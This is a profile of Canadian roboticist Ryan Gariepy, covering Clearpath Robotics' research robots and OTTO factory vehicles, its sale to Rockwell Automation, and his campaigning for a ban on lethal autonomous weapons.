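# Ryan Gariepy: Clearpath Robotics co-founder and campaigner against autonomous weapons

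## Who is Ryan Gariepy, and how did he come to found Clearpath Robotics?

Ryan Gariepy is a Canadian engineer who co-founded Clearpath Robotics, a maker of mobile robots in Kitchener-Waterloo, Ontario, in 2009 and was its chief technology officer. The American industrial automation company Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath in 2023, and Gariepy is now Rockwell's vice-president of robotics. He also chairs the Canadian Robotics Council, which promotes robotics as a source of economic growth. He became known outside the field because of Clearpath's 2014 pledge not to build "killer robots". Clearpath was the first robotics company to make that pledge, as Scott notes in *Q&A*, an April 2026 interview with Gariepy for the technology news site BetaKit.

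### Training and first jobs

Gariepy earned both his degrees at the University of Waterloo, a Bachelor of Applied Science in mechatronics engineering in 2009 and a Master of Applied Science in mechanical engineering in 2012, according to the university's *MME alum says Waterloo is shaping the future of robotics* (2026). Mechatronics combines mechanical, electrical and software engineering with systems design, which is the work of making the parts function as one machine. Matt Rendall, who became Clearpath's chief executive, graduated in the Waterloo programme's first class in 2008. In *Building Robots*, an interview with Waterloo EDC, the region's economic development agency, Rendall said that mechatronics engineers usually still have a specialty, and that the four founders included a mechanical, an electrical and a software specialist.

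Waterloo engineering students also do six paid work terms of four months each. Before graduating, Gariepy held jobs at companies including Honda, Kiva Systems and Aeryon Labs. Kiva made robots that fetch stock in warehouses, and later became part of Amazon. Most of the available information about his job there comes from a profile on The Org, a careers site, and the profile looks like an automatic paraphrase of Gariepy's own listing. According to the profile, he worked at Kiva in 2007 on the localization system, which lets a robot work out where it is, and helped to install the machines and fix them on site.

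The evidence for Aeryon is better, because there is a patent. The University of Waterloo's *All-weather drones are eyes in the sky during disasters* traces Aeryon to three Waterloo engineering graduates, David Kroetsch, Mike Peasgood and Steffen Lindner, who founded it in 2007 to make small hovering drones. Gariepy joined in 2008 and designed the prototype of the user interface for its Scout drone. In September of that year, while he was still an undergraduate, the first patent filing went in, and the US patent office granted Gariepy, Kroetsch and colleagues (2013), in *Method and system for directing unmanned vehicles*, a patent on a way of steering a drone by touching a map. (Gariepy's name comes first, but the four inventors are in alphabetical order.)

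The software was meant to let someone with little or no training fly a drone from a phone or small tablet. When the operator puts a finger on a point on the map, the software converts that pixel into ground coordinates and sends the drone toward them. The drone's speed is proportional to the remaining distance, so it slows as it approaches, and the operator can set a maximum speed. If the operator lifts the finger, the drone stops and hovers. The operator can also mark no-fly zones, and the software holds the drone in place if an order would take it into one.

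Aeryon's customers later used the Scout to monitor oil spills and to guide emergency deliveries to an ice-bound town. Bonoguore writes in *Aerial surveillance company still leading the flock* that it also "aided freedom fighters". So Gariepy had worked on a machine with both civilian and military uses before he had his own company.

### Starting the company

Clearpath's founders were Gariepy, Rendall, Bryan Webb and Patrick Martinson, all from the mechatronics programme. Gariepy told Morley in *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy*, an interview for the magazine Arms Control Today, that three of them were on a student robotics team and saw potential in what they were building. Rendall described less of a plan on RRE POV, a podcast from a venture capital firm that later invested in Clearpath. He said that nobody could get a job in mobile robotics at the time, so the friends had to create the jobs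 themselves, and he was not sure whether to call it a decision or "forced entrepreneurship".

Accounts differ on whether the founders were still students, mostly because they count different degrees. The University of Waterloo's *Clearpath Robotics* (2022) says they founded the firm while "still" studying mechatronics, and IEEE Entrepreneurship's *Clearpath Robotics Blazes a Trail With Its Self-Driving Warehouse Vehicles* (2016) says Gariepy did so during his bachelor's degree. But the university's *Made by Waterloo* says they launched it "immediately after graduating", and its *Robotics company co-founder cites Waterloo connection* (2026) calls them "fellow graduates". In Robohub's *Coming of age* (2015), Gariepy says they started in 2009 as they were finishing their undergraduate degrees. He then did his master's while the company was getting off the ground, which he did not recommend,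 so he was both a graduate and a student at the time. Rendall already had his bachelor's degree and received a second Waterloo degree in 2009.

Clearpath grew out of a robotic vehicle for clearing land mines, which Rendall and his fourth-year design team came up with, according to Hennessey (2014), in *Work Ethic*. In RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Used for Lifesaving Humanitarian Research* (2014), a company press release, Rendall said that the original plan was to clear mines using "a swarm of small mobile robots", and that the plan gave the company its name. Both items date from January 2014, months before the weapons pledge, so nobody made the story up to go with it. In a later magazine profile that Clearpath Robotics (2014) reposted, Rendall said that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had taught the public to think of robots as drones and bomb-disposal machines, and that the founders wanted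 to show a humanitarian use for the same technology.

Gariepy tells the story differently from Rendall. When Robohub asked him in 2015 why they had started the company, he talked about shovelling snow and about dangerous work in mining, farming and construction that machines could take over. He did not mention mines. He said starting the company was "less about the technology and more about the potential". Smartphones were making sensors cheap, and laptops and hybrid cars were doing the same for batteries. He gave much the same explanation to Robotics & Automation News (2026), saying that the parts a robot needs had matured for reasons unrelated to robotics, which made it possible to take robots out of the laboratory. His account is compatible with Rendall's, which gives the first application, and it explains why four people with no money could attempt it in 2009.

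They had very little. In *Building a robotics company* (2014), Gariepy recalled "a combination of school labs, living rooms, and basements". They also had desks at the Accelerator Centre, a Waterloo incubator set up for software firms, where the management complained about the oil spots. Rendall told the University of Waterloo's *Meet the Waterloo entrepreneurs driving the hardware revolution* that after everyone else had gone home, they covered the boardroom table with newspaper and ran an assembly line on it, with nine people in a room of at most 200 square feet.

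### Robots for laboratories

Clearpath made its money by selling robots to researchers. Rendall said on the podcast that roboticists spent 80% of their time getting the hardware to work and had 20% left for the algorithms they wanted to study. Clearpath aimed to reverse those proportions by selling them a working machine. Nobody seems to have measured the 80%, and Rendall had a commercial interest in the claim, but people outside the company had the same complaint. In *The Origin Story of ROS, the Linux of Robotics*, one of the two Stanford doctoral students who started ROS recalls that the researchers they talked to spent 90% of their time rewriting existing code and building a prototype to test it on.

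ROS, the Robot Operating System, is free, open-source software that gives robot developers shared tools and a common way for a robot's programs to exchange data. It reduced the need for developers to rewrite software, while Clearpath reduced the need for them to build their own prototypes, mainly by offering the Husky robot.

The Husky is an unmanned ground vehicle, meaning a wheeled or tracked robot that steers itself or is steered remotely. Its four wheels do not pivot, so it turns by driving the wheels on one side faster than those on the other and skidding round. The long-running A200 model is about a metre long, weighs 50 kg, carries up to 75 kg and moves at 1.0 metre per second at most, a slow walking pace. Those figures come from *A Ground Mobile Robot for Autonomous Terrestrial Laser Scanning-Based Field Phenotyping* (2024), a project that used a Husky to carry a laser scanner around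 a field and measure crops. A charge typically lasts three hours, according to Wessling (2022), in *ROS 2 now available on Clearpath Robotics' Husky UGV*. Buyers add the cameras, laser scanners, satellite positioning or robot arms that their research needs.

One of them was RoboTech Vision, a Slovak software company that had found building its own test robot too slow. Buying a Husky let some of its engineers develop navigation algorithms on it while others built the company's own robot, according to Guillen's *Developing a Universal Algorithm for Mobile Robots With Husky UGV*. Guillen works for Clearpath, so this is a customer story that the seller chose. The Husky also revived the mine-clearing idea. Clearpath gave one to the University of Coimbra in Portugal, where researchers fitted it with ground-penetrating radar and a metal detector on an arm. Trouble with the arm interrupted the first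 field tests in 2013.

ROS support made a robot easier for customers to set up. For the Husky, the instructions in Clearpath Robotics' *Husky (ROS Groovy)* give one command to install the robot's software and another to start it, after which the user plugs in a joystick. Roboticists at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, planned to buy the Heron, Clearpath's small robotic boat, which had a ROS interface, but Clearpath discontinued it before they could order. They instead bought a Norwegian boat, the Otter, which had no ROS support. Sears, Cooper and colleagues (2024) describe in *OtterROS* what the group had to do next.

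The Otter's onboard computer broadcast its position, speed and motor state in the manufacturer's own format. The group wrote a program to translate each message into a ROS "topic", a named channel that other programs can read, and to translate commands back. They had to add a second computer to run it. The boat still sent no accelerometer readings, and it reported how fast the propellers were turning but not in which direction. With the translator in place, the group could build its own steering controller and test it on the water.

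The Otter's lack of ROS support meant extra programming for Sears and colleagues, but they accepted this because they judged the Otter better than the Heron in every other respect, with a rated endurance of 20 hours against 2. They then released their code so that the next buyer would not have to write it again.

### The open-source bet

Clearpath claims that the Husky was the first field robot with ROS support from the factory. Wessling also calls it, more carefully, one of the first robots with official support outside Willow Garage, the California laboratory that developed ROS. Gariepy told Robohub that he had a reason for supporting ROS early. However large Clearpath grew, there would always be more smart people building robots outside the company than inside it, so it made sense to use their work and hire from among them. His example was software for logging a robot's data, because nobody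 makes money from having a better logger and a good free one saves everybody money.

Clearpath contributed drivers and utilities to ROS but kept its software for planning, mapping and managing vehicles closed. Gariepy called that software the "secret sauce". By 2015 the company was also selling its knowledge of ROS to corporate research departments (RoboticsTomorrow, *Clearpath Robotics Announces ROS Consulting Program for Enterprise R&D Projects*, 2015). Rendall has described an unplanned benefit in recruiting. Students who learned robotics on Clearpath's yellow machines applied to the company when they graduated because they knew its name.

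Gariepy also put time into ROS itself. ROSCon's *Organizing committee* page lists him as one of four organizers of the first ROSCon, the conference for ROS developers, held in St. Paul, Minnesota, in 2012. Clearpath brought two Huskies for people to try, according to Clearpath Robotics (2012). He was still on the committee in 2014. Also in 2012, he joined the five-person founding board of the Open Source Robotics Foundation (also known as Open Robotics), the non-profit that took over ROS from Willow Garage. IEEE Spectrum's *Open Source Robotics Foundation Officially Announced* reported that the foundation's first significant money came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, for work on a robot simulator. Gariepy kept his seat when the foundation's commercial arm was sold in December 2022, and the Open Source Robotics Alliance still lists him as a director. His work was public-spirited,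 and it also helped Clearpath, whose products became more useful as people wrote more ROS programs.

### Whose money?

In *Made by Waterloo*, Gariepy says Clearpath was unusual among robotics companies because it "went commercial first, without early venture capital or military funding".

The part about venture capital is accurate. Rendall recalls that banks would not lend to recent graduates with no assets, even when the company had orders. About a year in, a few angel investors, private individuals who back young firms, provided enough money to build the robots that customers had already ordered. According to the notes to an episode of the podcast Founders in Arms, the company raised a total of $300,000 over five years and was profitable after 18 months. It received its first venture capital in 2015.

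The military part is harder to check. Gariepy told Robohub that many of the first customers were Canadian universities, and the Trillium Network, which follows Ontario manufacturing, names Waterloo, British Columbia, MIT and Harvard among the clients. That fits his claim, but by January 2014 a Clearpath press release listed "military environments" among those the company served, and Gariepy said in his interview with Morley that it worked with the Canadian government and the research arms of the US Navy, Army and Air Force. None of these sources gives the date of the first military order. His claim is believable if it means that no army paid to start the company, but not if it means that Clearpath avoided military customers.

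As chief technology officer, Gariepy was responsible for product strategy, system architecture, design and test reviews, patents and the management of research and development, according to The Org. In 2014 he was directing work on the robots' self-driving software, new research vehicles, surveying equipment and custom industrial machines. In 2015, when the company had about 100 staff, he described his job as less about inventing things than deciding what each team should spend its time on. The Husky had not needed that kind of management. He told Robotics & Automation News that "a small handful of us" built it and scaled it up in a few years, whereas OTTO, the company's line of factory vehicles, "took hundreds of us and over a decade".

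## How did Clearpath get into factories, and what does Gariepy do at Rockwell now?

Clearpath launched OTTO Motors in 2015, six years after it began building robots for laboratories. OTTO makes autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), vehicles that use a map and sensors to find their way through a factory or warehouse. They carry parts and finished goods that people would otherwise move by forklift.

Gariepy says Clearpath set out to speed up robotics research and meant to go into manufacturing "once commercially viable applications emerged". He gave this account in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Rockwell Automation’s Ryan Gariepy to Expand Autonomous Solutions Beyond Material Handling*, a profile and interview that accompanied an award from the magazine. The profile itself goes further and describes factories as part of the company's mission from 2009. That is probably hindsight, since the founders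 had earlier talked about shovelling snow and clearing land mines instead.

The more obvious reason was commercial. Factories move material all day between stores, machines and assembly lines, and when Rockwell Automation (2023) announced that it was buying Clearpath, it called this one of industry's "most complex and inefficient tasks" and a common cause of bottlenecks. A laboratory might need one or two Huskies, but a car plant can use dozens of the same vehicle, all doing the same job every day.

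Gariepy had also worked at a similar business: in Control Global's *Rockwell Automation stakes its claim in the future of robotics*, he describes himself as "the first intern at Kiva Systems", the warehouse robot company. Kiva's robots navigated by reading stickers on the floor in areas closed to people. OTTO's vehicles needed a different method because factory floors are full of people, forklifts and objects left there temporarily. Gariepy's duties as chief technology officer extended to OTTO.

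### How an AMR carries a load

Suppose a worker on an assembly line is running out of gearboxes, and the spares are on a pallet at the other end of the building.

The vehicle needs a map before it can work. During installation, someone drives it round the building while its laser scanners measure the distance to walls, racks and machines. Software turns those measurements into a floor plan, and engineers mark where vehicles may collect and drop loads and where they may not go.

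The worker then requests the pallet with a button or a tablet, or the factory's own software detects low stock and sends the request. The request goes to the fleet software, which manages all the vehicles in the building and assigns the job to one of them, normally one that is free, nearby and sufficiently charged.

That vehicle can estimate its position by counting the turns of its wheels, but wheels slip and the errors add up. So it keeps correcting the estimate by comparing what its scanners detect with the stored map. OTTO's scanners sweep the room more than 30 times per second, according to Rockwell Automation's *First Autonomous Mobile Robots Roll Off the Line* (2025). At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, a vehicle travels less than five centimetres between sweeps.

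The vehicle plans a route across the map from its position to its destination, much as a car's navigation system plans one along roads. It drives to the store, takes the pallet on its flat top and sets off for the assembly line.

On the way, the vehicle detects a crate that is not on the map. If there is room, it steers round the crate. If the crate blocks the whole aisle, the software plans a route down another one. The vehicles also share their positions, so each receives the location of another coming round a corner before its own scanners could detect it.

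A planning error could injure a person who steps out in front, so vehicles of this kind usually have a separate safety system that stops the wheels when anything enters a zone around the vehicle, whatever the route planner is doing. Gariepy still makes this point about newer software. "You can have the best AI possible, but you still need something safe", he told Control Global.

An automated guided vehicle, or AGV, is the older kind of factory vehicle and follows a fixed route, often along a wire, a strip of tape or a line of reflectors. When an AGV meets the same crate, it stops until somebody moves the crate, and any vehicles behind it have to wait. If the factory rearranges its machines, someone has to lay out the route again. These problems matter less in a plant where the layout seldom changes and people keep the aisles clear, and where it helps that an AGV is predictable. An AMR also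 has to wait if the blocked aisle is the only way through.

OTTO's first model, later sold as the OTTO 1500, could carry 1,500 kg, about the weight of a family car and twenty times the Husky's load. A mistake with a load that heavy can crush somebody or wreck a machine, which helps explain why OTTO took so many more people and years to develop than the Husky.

Supply & Demand Chain Executive credits OTTO with deploying the first commercial heavy-load AMR and "the first productive fleet over 100 ...". The magazine gives no customer or date for either, and it chose its winners from written applications, so the claims may well have come from Rockwell. Amazon was running thousands of Kiva robots before OTTO existed, so the fleet claim can only be true if robots that follow stickers don't count as AMRs. That distinction is reasonable, but readers who don't know about it will overestimate what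 OTTO did first.

### The sale to Rockwell

Rockwell Automation, based in Milwaukee, makes the equipment that controls factories. Its best-known products include programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that run the machines on a production line. Rockwell announced on 5 September 2023 that it had agreed to buy Clearpath. It announced the completion of the deal on 2 October (Rockwell Automation, 2023). Clearpath's research business and OTTO both became part of Intelligent Devices, one of Rockwell's three operating segments.

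Rockwell wanted OTTO more than it wanted the research robots. Its controllers already ran factory machines, and with OTTO it could also sell the vehicles that carry parts between them. Blake Moret, Rockwell's chief executive, said that plant managers had long dreamed of combining the two. The September announcement is almost entirely about factory vehicles. Florian Pestoni of InOrbit, a robot software company that worked with Clearpath, said in Control Design's *Rockwell Automation to add Otto Motors AMRs to its portfolio* that many roboticists had started their careers on Clearpath's research robots, but that OTTO had "likely motivated the acquisition". Rockwell also acquired the research business, and listed the military among its existing markets. Neither of Rockwell's two announcements mentioned Clearpath's pledge on weapons.

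Rockwell did not publish a price at the time, but Robotics & Automation News cited media reports that it might be $600 million. Rockwell Automation's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) puts the total at $609.0 million: $566.0 million in cash, net of the cash Clearpath held, and $43.0 million in "contingent consideration".

Contingent consideration is money that a buyer will owe the sellers only if a condition is met after the sale. Clearpath's sellers could earn up to $50 million more if the company met revenue targets, which it had set for itself before the deal, in two periods ending in February 2024 and February 2025. Rockwell had to put a value on this promise when it recorded the purchase, so it weighted several scenarios by how likely they seemed and arrived at $43.0 million.

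Clearpath did much worse than that. Rockwell had valued the payment for the first period at $17.5 million but paid $9.8 million. It had valued the second at $25.5 million but cut that estimate to $4.5 million by 30 September 2024. If that last estimate was right, the sellers received about $580 million in all, rather than the $609 million Rockwell had estimated on the day of the purchase.

Because Clearpath's sales fell short, Rockwell expected to pay $28.7 million less and recorded the difference as income. This made Intelligent Devices, the segment that owned Clearpath, look slightly more profitable. In its results for the year, Rockwell Automation (2024) named the adjustment as one of the things that had supported the segment's profit margin.

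Rockwell had also told investors that Clearpath would add one percentage point to its revenue growth in the 2024 financial year, or about $90 million based on the previous year's revenue of $9,058 million. Clearpath and Verve, a cybersecurity firm that Rockwell bought a month later, together brought in $83.5 million and made a net loss of $52.8 million. Rockwell does not report the two companies' results separately, so Clearpath's own sales were below $83.5 million, but the exact figure and its share of the loss are unknown. Demand for factory equipment was weak that year, and Rockwell's total sales fell by 9%. AMR sales were still expected to grow, though. Both of Rockwell's 2023 announcements cited a forecast from the research firm Interact Analysis that sales of AMRs to manufacturers would rise by about 30% a year.

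In its accounts, Rockwell valued Clearpath's technology at $269.9 million, its trademarks at $41.6 million and its customer relationships at only $1.9 million. Another $283.1 million was goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any particular asset and pays mostly in the hope of future earnings. These are accountants' estimates and depend on assumptions, such as that the technology would become obsolete over 12 years. But they suggest that Rockwell was paying far more for what Gariepy's engineers had built, and what it might earn, than for the customers Clearpath already had.

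### Vice-president of robotics

Gariepy stayed on after the sale. He told Supply & Demand Chain Executive that he was responsible for "technology integration" for 18 months, which presumably meant getting Clearpath's products and Rockwell's to work together. He became vice-president of robotics in July 2025. Many biographies still give his old title, chief technology officer of Clearpath.

His current job covers research and development, strategic planning, internal and external partnerships, comparing technologies, and public speaking about robotics. He reviews engineering work and helps decide where Rockwell invests over the long term. His main task for the year after the interview was to give Rockwell a single robotics strategy, because until then each product group had set its own goals.

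The magazine also credits him with helping to set up Rockwell's Robotics Center of Excellence but doesn't explain what that is. In a large company, the phrase usually means a group of specialists who work for all the other departments. That would fit the task, since a company with robotics work spread across many product groups needs someone who can keep track of it all.

Gariepy described Rockwell's robotics strategy at Automation Fair, the company's annual trade show, in November 2025. He said people associate robotics with Tesla and Nvidia, or with older robot makers such as FANUC and ABB, but not with Rockwell. He proposed that Rockwell sell components and software to other companies that build robots, especially for specialised uses that the big robot makers overlook, rather than compete with the better-known companies across the whole market. One product, Unified Robot Control, combines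 Rockwell's motor-control technology with open-source tools such as ROS, which Clearpath had also used in its research robots.

He also used the show to warn about "vibe coding", having AI write software from a plain-language description. He said it makes new robot functions easier to build than ever, but deploying and updating them is risky without a reliable safety and control system underneath. Rockwell sells such systems, so the warning also promotes its products, but it is still sound advice for anyone whose software moves heavy machines around people.

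Gariepy then demonstrated a program that answers questions about a fleet of robots. A user can ask, for example, why a robot stops for so long in aisle one, and the program replies with an explanation, pictures and a 3D view of the factory. Control Global reports that Rockwell has gathered tens of thousands of hours of robot data for such purposes. Rockwell claimed in 2023 that OTTO had already done over five million hours of production work, so the data covers a small share of what the vehicles have done.

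### Why trials stay trials

Gariepy says one of the most common problems he sees is "pilot purgatory", where a factory successfully tries out a few robots but goes no further. He told Supply & Demand Chain Executive that this often happens when a company treats the project as an experiment, without deciding in advance what would count as success or making someone who runs the plant responsible for it. When the trial ends, the company has no agreed reason to buy more robots and no one to argue for them.

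He gave two more reasons. Some companies start with something too complicated, when a simple, proven use would have taught their staff how to work with robots and given them some confidence. Others treat suppliers as interchangeable, and start over with a new one when they hit a problem or see a lower price.

This last piece of advice suits Rockwell, because a customer who follows it will be slower to leave and will bargain less hard. Gariepy may still be right, because fitting a fleet of vehicles into a factory's safety rules and software takes a long time, and a company that changes supplier has to redo much of that work. But he gave no figures on how many trials fail or why, and he left out a reason a factory manager might give, that the robots are sometimes not worth the money. Clearpath's missed sales targets are at least consistent with customers being slower to buy than the company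 had expected.

### Milwaukee and AGILOX

On 30 October 2025, Rockwell announced that the first OTTO vehicles had come off a new production line at its Milwaukee headquarters. The line occupies 25,000 square feet and makes two models, the OTTO 600 and the OTTO 1200. Every OTTO vehicle drives more than 15 miles in testing before it ships. Rockwell said the line made it the largest industrial automation company building autonomous mobile robots in the United States. "Largest" refers to the size of Rockwell, which had about 26,000 employees, and not to the number of robots it builds.

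Rockwell also said that production in Ontario would continue and that Milwaukee would add capacity closer to American customers. This matters for Gariepy's other role as chair of the Canadian Robotics Council. Clearpath is a good example of a successful Canadian robotics company, but it now has an American owner, which has started making some of its vehicles in Wisconsin.

Rockwell took a larger step on 19 November 2026, when it announced an agreement to buy AGILOX, an Austrian company founded in 2017 that also makes AMRs. Rockwell Automation (2026) said the purchase would speed up its strategy in "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines. AGILOX has more than 250 employees and has deployed over 2,500 robots, according to ABC Bourse's *Rockwell Automation signe un accord pour acquérir le fabricant autrichien d’AMR AGILOX* (2026). AGILOX will join Clearpath in the Intelligent Devices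 segment.

The two companies' products don't overlap much. OTTO's vehicles are flatbeds that carry a load on top, while AGILOX specialises in self-driving forklifts, which can pick a pallet up from the floor and put it down again. Coppernoll (2026) reports in *Rockwell Automation, Incorporated, has entered into a definitive agreement* that OTTO is strong in North America and AGILOX in Europe. Rockwell expects the purchase to more than double its AMR business. If it expects this to happen immediately, AGILOX is already bigger than OTTO, and the business that Gariepy helped to build over a decade will be the smaller part of Rockwell's AMR operation.

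The deal still needs approval from regulators, and Rockwell expects to complete it between January and March 2027, the second quarter of its financial year. Neither Coppernoll nor ABC Bourse mentions Gariepy, and the only executives they quote are Moret and AGILOX's two founders. He could well have been involved, though, since his job includes strategy and outside partnerships.

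## How did he come to speak against autonomous weapons?

Gariepy came to the subject of weapons through selling robots. He told Morley in 2015 that Clearpath was always promoting autonomous machines to companies and governments, and that its staff occasionally came across a use that seemed wrong for a robot. Sometimes the use made no business sense. He thought using robots as weapons might be inhumane as well as "incredibly risky".

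He also noticed people writing more about the issue, and named three works: *Losing Humanity*, a report by Human Rights Watch; *Wired for War*, a book by Peter W. Singer about robots in warfare; and *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a textbook by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Human Rights Watch wanted governments to ban weapons that choose and fire on targets without a human, before anyone deployed them. Arkin thought such weapons, "if done properly", might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, according to Human Rights Watch's *Should machines be permitted to take a human life?* (2014), so Gariepy knew of at least one serious argument for the weapons he came to oppose.

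His dates are slightly off. He placed *Losing Humanity* in 2013, but Human Rights Watch issued it on 19 November 2012, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Losing Humanity report*. He also put Arkin's book before Singer's, though both came out in 2009. He was speaking by telephone and may have been thinking of a different report. In Robohub's *Clearpath's public stance on Killer Robots sets precedence in corporate responsibility* (2014), he had said that Clearpath began following the issue closely in April 2013, when Christof Heyns, the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, published a report on it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, launched that month.

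Gariepy had another reason to get involved as an engineer at a small company. He told Morley that people treated the issue as if governments decided what robotics research took place, when private industry was quickly coming to dominate the field. He concluded that the technology might exist before countries could agree on what to do about it.

Just before Christmas 2013, Clearpath's staff spent a Friday afternoon debating lethal autonomous weapons. The company then polled them, and Gariepy drafted a public statement. Robohub says the decision rested on the employees' wishes but doesn't give the poll's result, so it is unclear how many disagreed.

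### The open letter of August 2014

Clearpath, which then had 56 employees, published the statement on 13 August 2014 as an open letter to the public. The letter describes the development of killer robots as "unwise, unethical" and calls for an international ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* reprints the letter in full.

Gariepy used the term "killer robot" narrowly, to mean a lethal autonomous weapons system, which he defined as one in which no human makes the final decision to take a potentially lethal action. He didn't apply the term to every machine built for an army or every machine that acts without human direction.

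A drone that fires a missile when its remote pilot gives the order is therefore not a killer robot, and neither is a driverless truck that carries shells to the front. Human Rights Watch describes a less clear case, a Samsung sentry gun on the border between North and South Korea. Its sensors detect movement and alert a command centre, where soldiers decide whether to fire. Under Gariepy's definition, it would become a lethal autonomous weapon if the army let it fire by itself. A gun that fires unless a supervisor cancels the shot in time is harder to classify, because the definition doesn't specify whether a supervisor who can cancel a shot, but might never do so, is making the final decision.

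In its introduction, the campaign quotes a statement from the company that Clearpath had "vouched to not manufacture weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop", meaning robots that can attack without a human's approval. The letter itself doesn't include this promise. Gariepy was blunter when he spoke to Robohub: "not only do we not build them, we don't believe anybody should build them".

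Clearpath's pledge ruled out one kind of weapon but left most of the military market open. The company kept its military customers, including Canada's Department of National Defence and the US Department of Defense. It said it would continue to supply them with autonomous systems, "especially" for work with direct civilian uses, such as logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue. "Especially" leaves room for other work, and reconnaissance can include finding targets for someone else to attack.

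The campaign said Clearpath was "believed to be the first company" to make such a declaration, and Human Rights Watch was equally careful. Others soon made the claim without qualification, as in the title of Hennessey's *Here's the World's First Robotics Company* (2014), which appeared on Clearpath's own website two days after the letter. The claim is probably true, since no earlier pledge by a company has been found. By then 272 engineers and scientists from 37 countries had signed a call for a ban, but they signed as individuals.

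Paul Hannon, who ran Mines Action Canada, one of the campaign's founding members, told Robohub that Clearpath's pledge was probably harder for a Canadian company than an American one, because so much research money comes from the United States. Robohub's writer pointed out that Clearpath was young and wasn't publicly traded, unlike Samsung or iRobot, which made battlefield robots as well as vacuum cleaners. Both points seem fair, since Clearpath could lose military customers but had far fewer investors to persuade.

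### Speaking at the United Nations

On 21 October 2014, ten weeks after the letter, Gariepy spoke in New York at a side event of the UN General Assembly, a meeting alongside the official sessions where people can brief diplomats but nobody votes. The other panellists were Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against land mines, and Miriam Struyk of the Dutch peace organisation PAX. More than two dozen countries sent someone, according to Clearpath Robotics, and Heyns, whose report had drawn Clearpath's attention to the issue, sat next to Gariepy.

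He described the company's commitment more broadly than before, saying Clearpath would not develop lethal autonomous weapons and would also turn down opportunities that might encourage their development. Delegates put many of their questions to him because he knew the technology. He told them that these weapons were a long way from being safe, but that somebody could already deploy an unsafe one very cheaply. He was surprised to learn afterwards that few earlier discussions had included anyone who knew how the machines worked.

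Clearpath's blog says Gariepy "definitely made an impact" at the event, but that is his own opinion.

The official talks took place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind people. Its member states first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014. When they met again in 2015, Gariepy gave a lunchtime talk on why Clearpath had made its pledge. Over beers afterwards, a writer for The New Atlantis (2015), an American magazine, asked him where he would draw the line.

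The writer asked Gariepy whether Clearpath would work on a client's autonomous tank if the job were only to improve its navigation so that it didn't run anybody over. Gariepy refused immediately, saying, "You just admitted it's a lethal autonomous weapon, so I won't work on it." That was stricter than the original promise, which was about manufacturing. The writer then asked about a drone that patrols an estate with a taser, and about a missile that uses one of Gariepy's patented algorithms to turn away from people. Gariepy threw up his hands and said, "I don't want to think about all that ..."

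He said the people who debated such details for a living should work them out and tell him what to do. As a private entrepreneur, he could decide each case as it came up and change his mind unless a law prevented it, and he wanted such a law. His answer was honest, but it shows how little an outsider could rely on the pledge. Clearpath had ruled out the obvious cases, but nobody could know in advance what it would do about the rest.

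### What the pledge cost Clearpath

Gariepy told Morley that many of the engineers who applied to Clearpath raised the issue. In Geneva he acknowledged that the pledge had helped him recruit very good engineers, a benefit he hadn't expected. He also expected "a partial loss in military contracts at some point", which suggests that the company hadn't lost much by 2015.

In the letter, Gariepy had written that Clearpath had "more to lose than others might" by taking a stand. The New Atlantis doubted this because the pledge had brought the company so much free publicity, but neither side had figures. Clearpath grew from 56 employees to about 100 within roughly a year, but it also launched its factory business and raised venture capital in 2015, so the growth is weak evidence of the pledge's effect. Gariepy does not name, in any of his accounts, a contract that Clearpath lost or refused because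 of the pledge.

### Joining other people's letters

After 2014 Gariepy mostly added his name to joint statements. In 2015 he signed an open letter calling for a ban, along with more than 1,000 others from AI and related fields, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. (Morley dates it to June, but the organisers released it in late July.)

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed another letter about lethal autonomous weapons, addressed to the United Nations. Gariepy was the first to sign, according to Clearpath Robotics (2017). Musk signed again, as did Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, released the letter at a conference in Melbourne. Gariepy complained that the UN was still delaying discussions he had called urgent in 2014.

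Clearpath called this the first official joint stance by AI and robotics companies. That overstates it a little, since the signers were founders, whose signatures don't commit their companies. In the same press release, Matt Rendall said that the founders had made "a very conscious and deliberate choice" from the beginning to build robots that improve humanity rather than destroy it. The original plan to clear land mines supports him. But the staff debated autonomous weapons only in the company's fifth year, and the press release also lists the military among Clearpath's markets, so he probably made the history sound simpler than it was.

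The July 2018 pledge did commit companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised it, and 150 companies and more than 2,400 individuals signed, according to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots*. Clearpath signed together with OTTO Motors, so the pledge also covered the factory vehicles.

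The signatories promised not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone else in doing so. In 2014 Clearpath had pledged in writing only not to manufacture them. The additions matter because Clearpath mostly sells robots for other people to modify, and a customer can use one to make a weapon.

### Clearpath robots with guns

Gariepy already knew that some customers' robots had ended up armed. In a talk in Waterloo, probably in late 2018, he described photographs of Clearpath robots fitted with automatic weapons, according to Communitech, an organisation that supports local technology companies. Project Ploughshares, a disarmament group, hosted the talk. By then, both it and Clearpath belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

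Early in the talk, he said Clearpath was a defence contractor. It had worked with the arms manufacturers Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics and, he believed, with every branch of the American and Canadian forces. He thought supplying the military was "actually a good thing to do". He used the photographs to answer people who thought Clearpath should refuse such customers. Clearpath had sold one of the armed robots to a university, which he believed had then lent it to a private company. "We had no control over this", he said, and turning away defence contractors wouldn't have prevented it.

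He was less worried about military buyers. They "self-select", he said, because anyone who wants to build an autonomous weapon knows that Clearpath won't provide support or accept a follow-up contract. This is plausible for a large weapons programme, which needs spare parts and help from the manufacturer for years. Refusing support and further contracts would do less to stop somebody who wants to bolt a gun to a single robot, and Clearpath was selling to about 500 universities.

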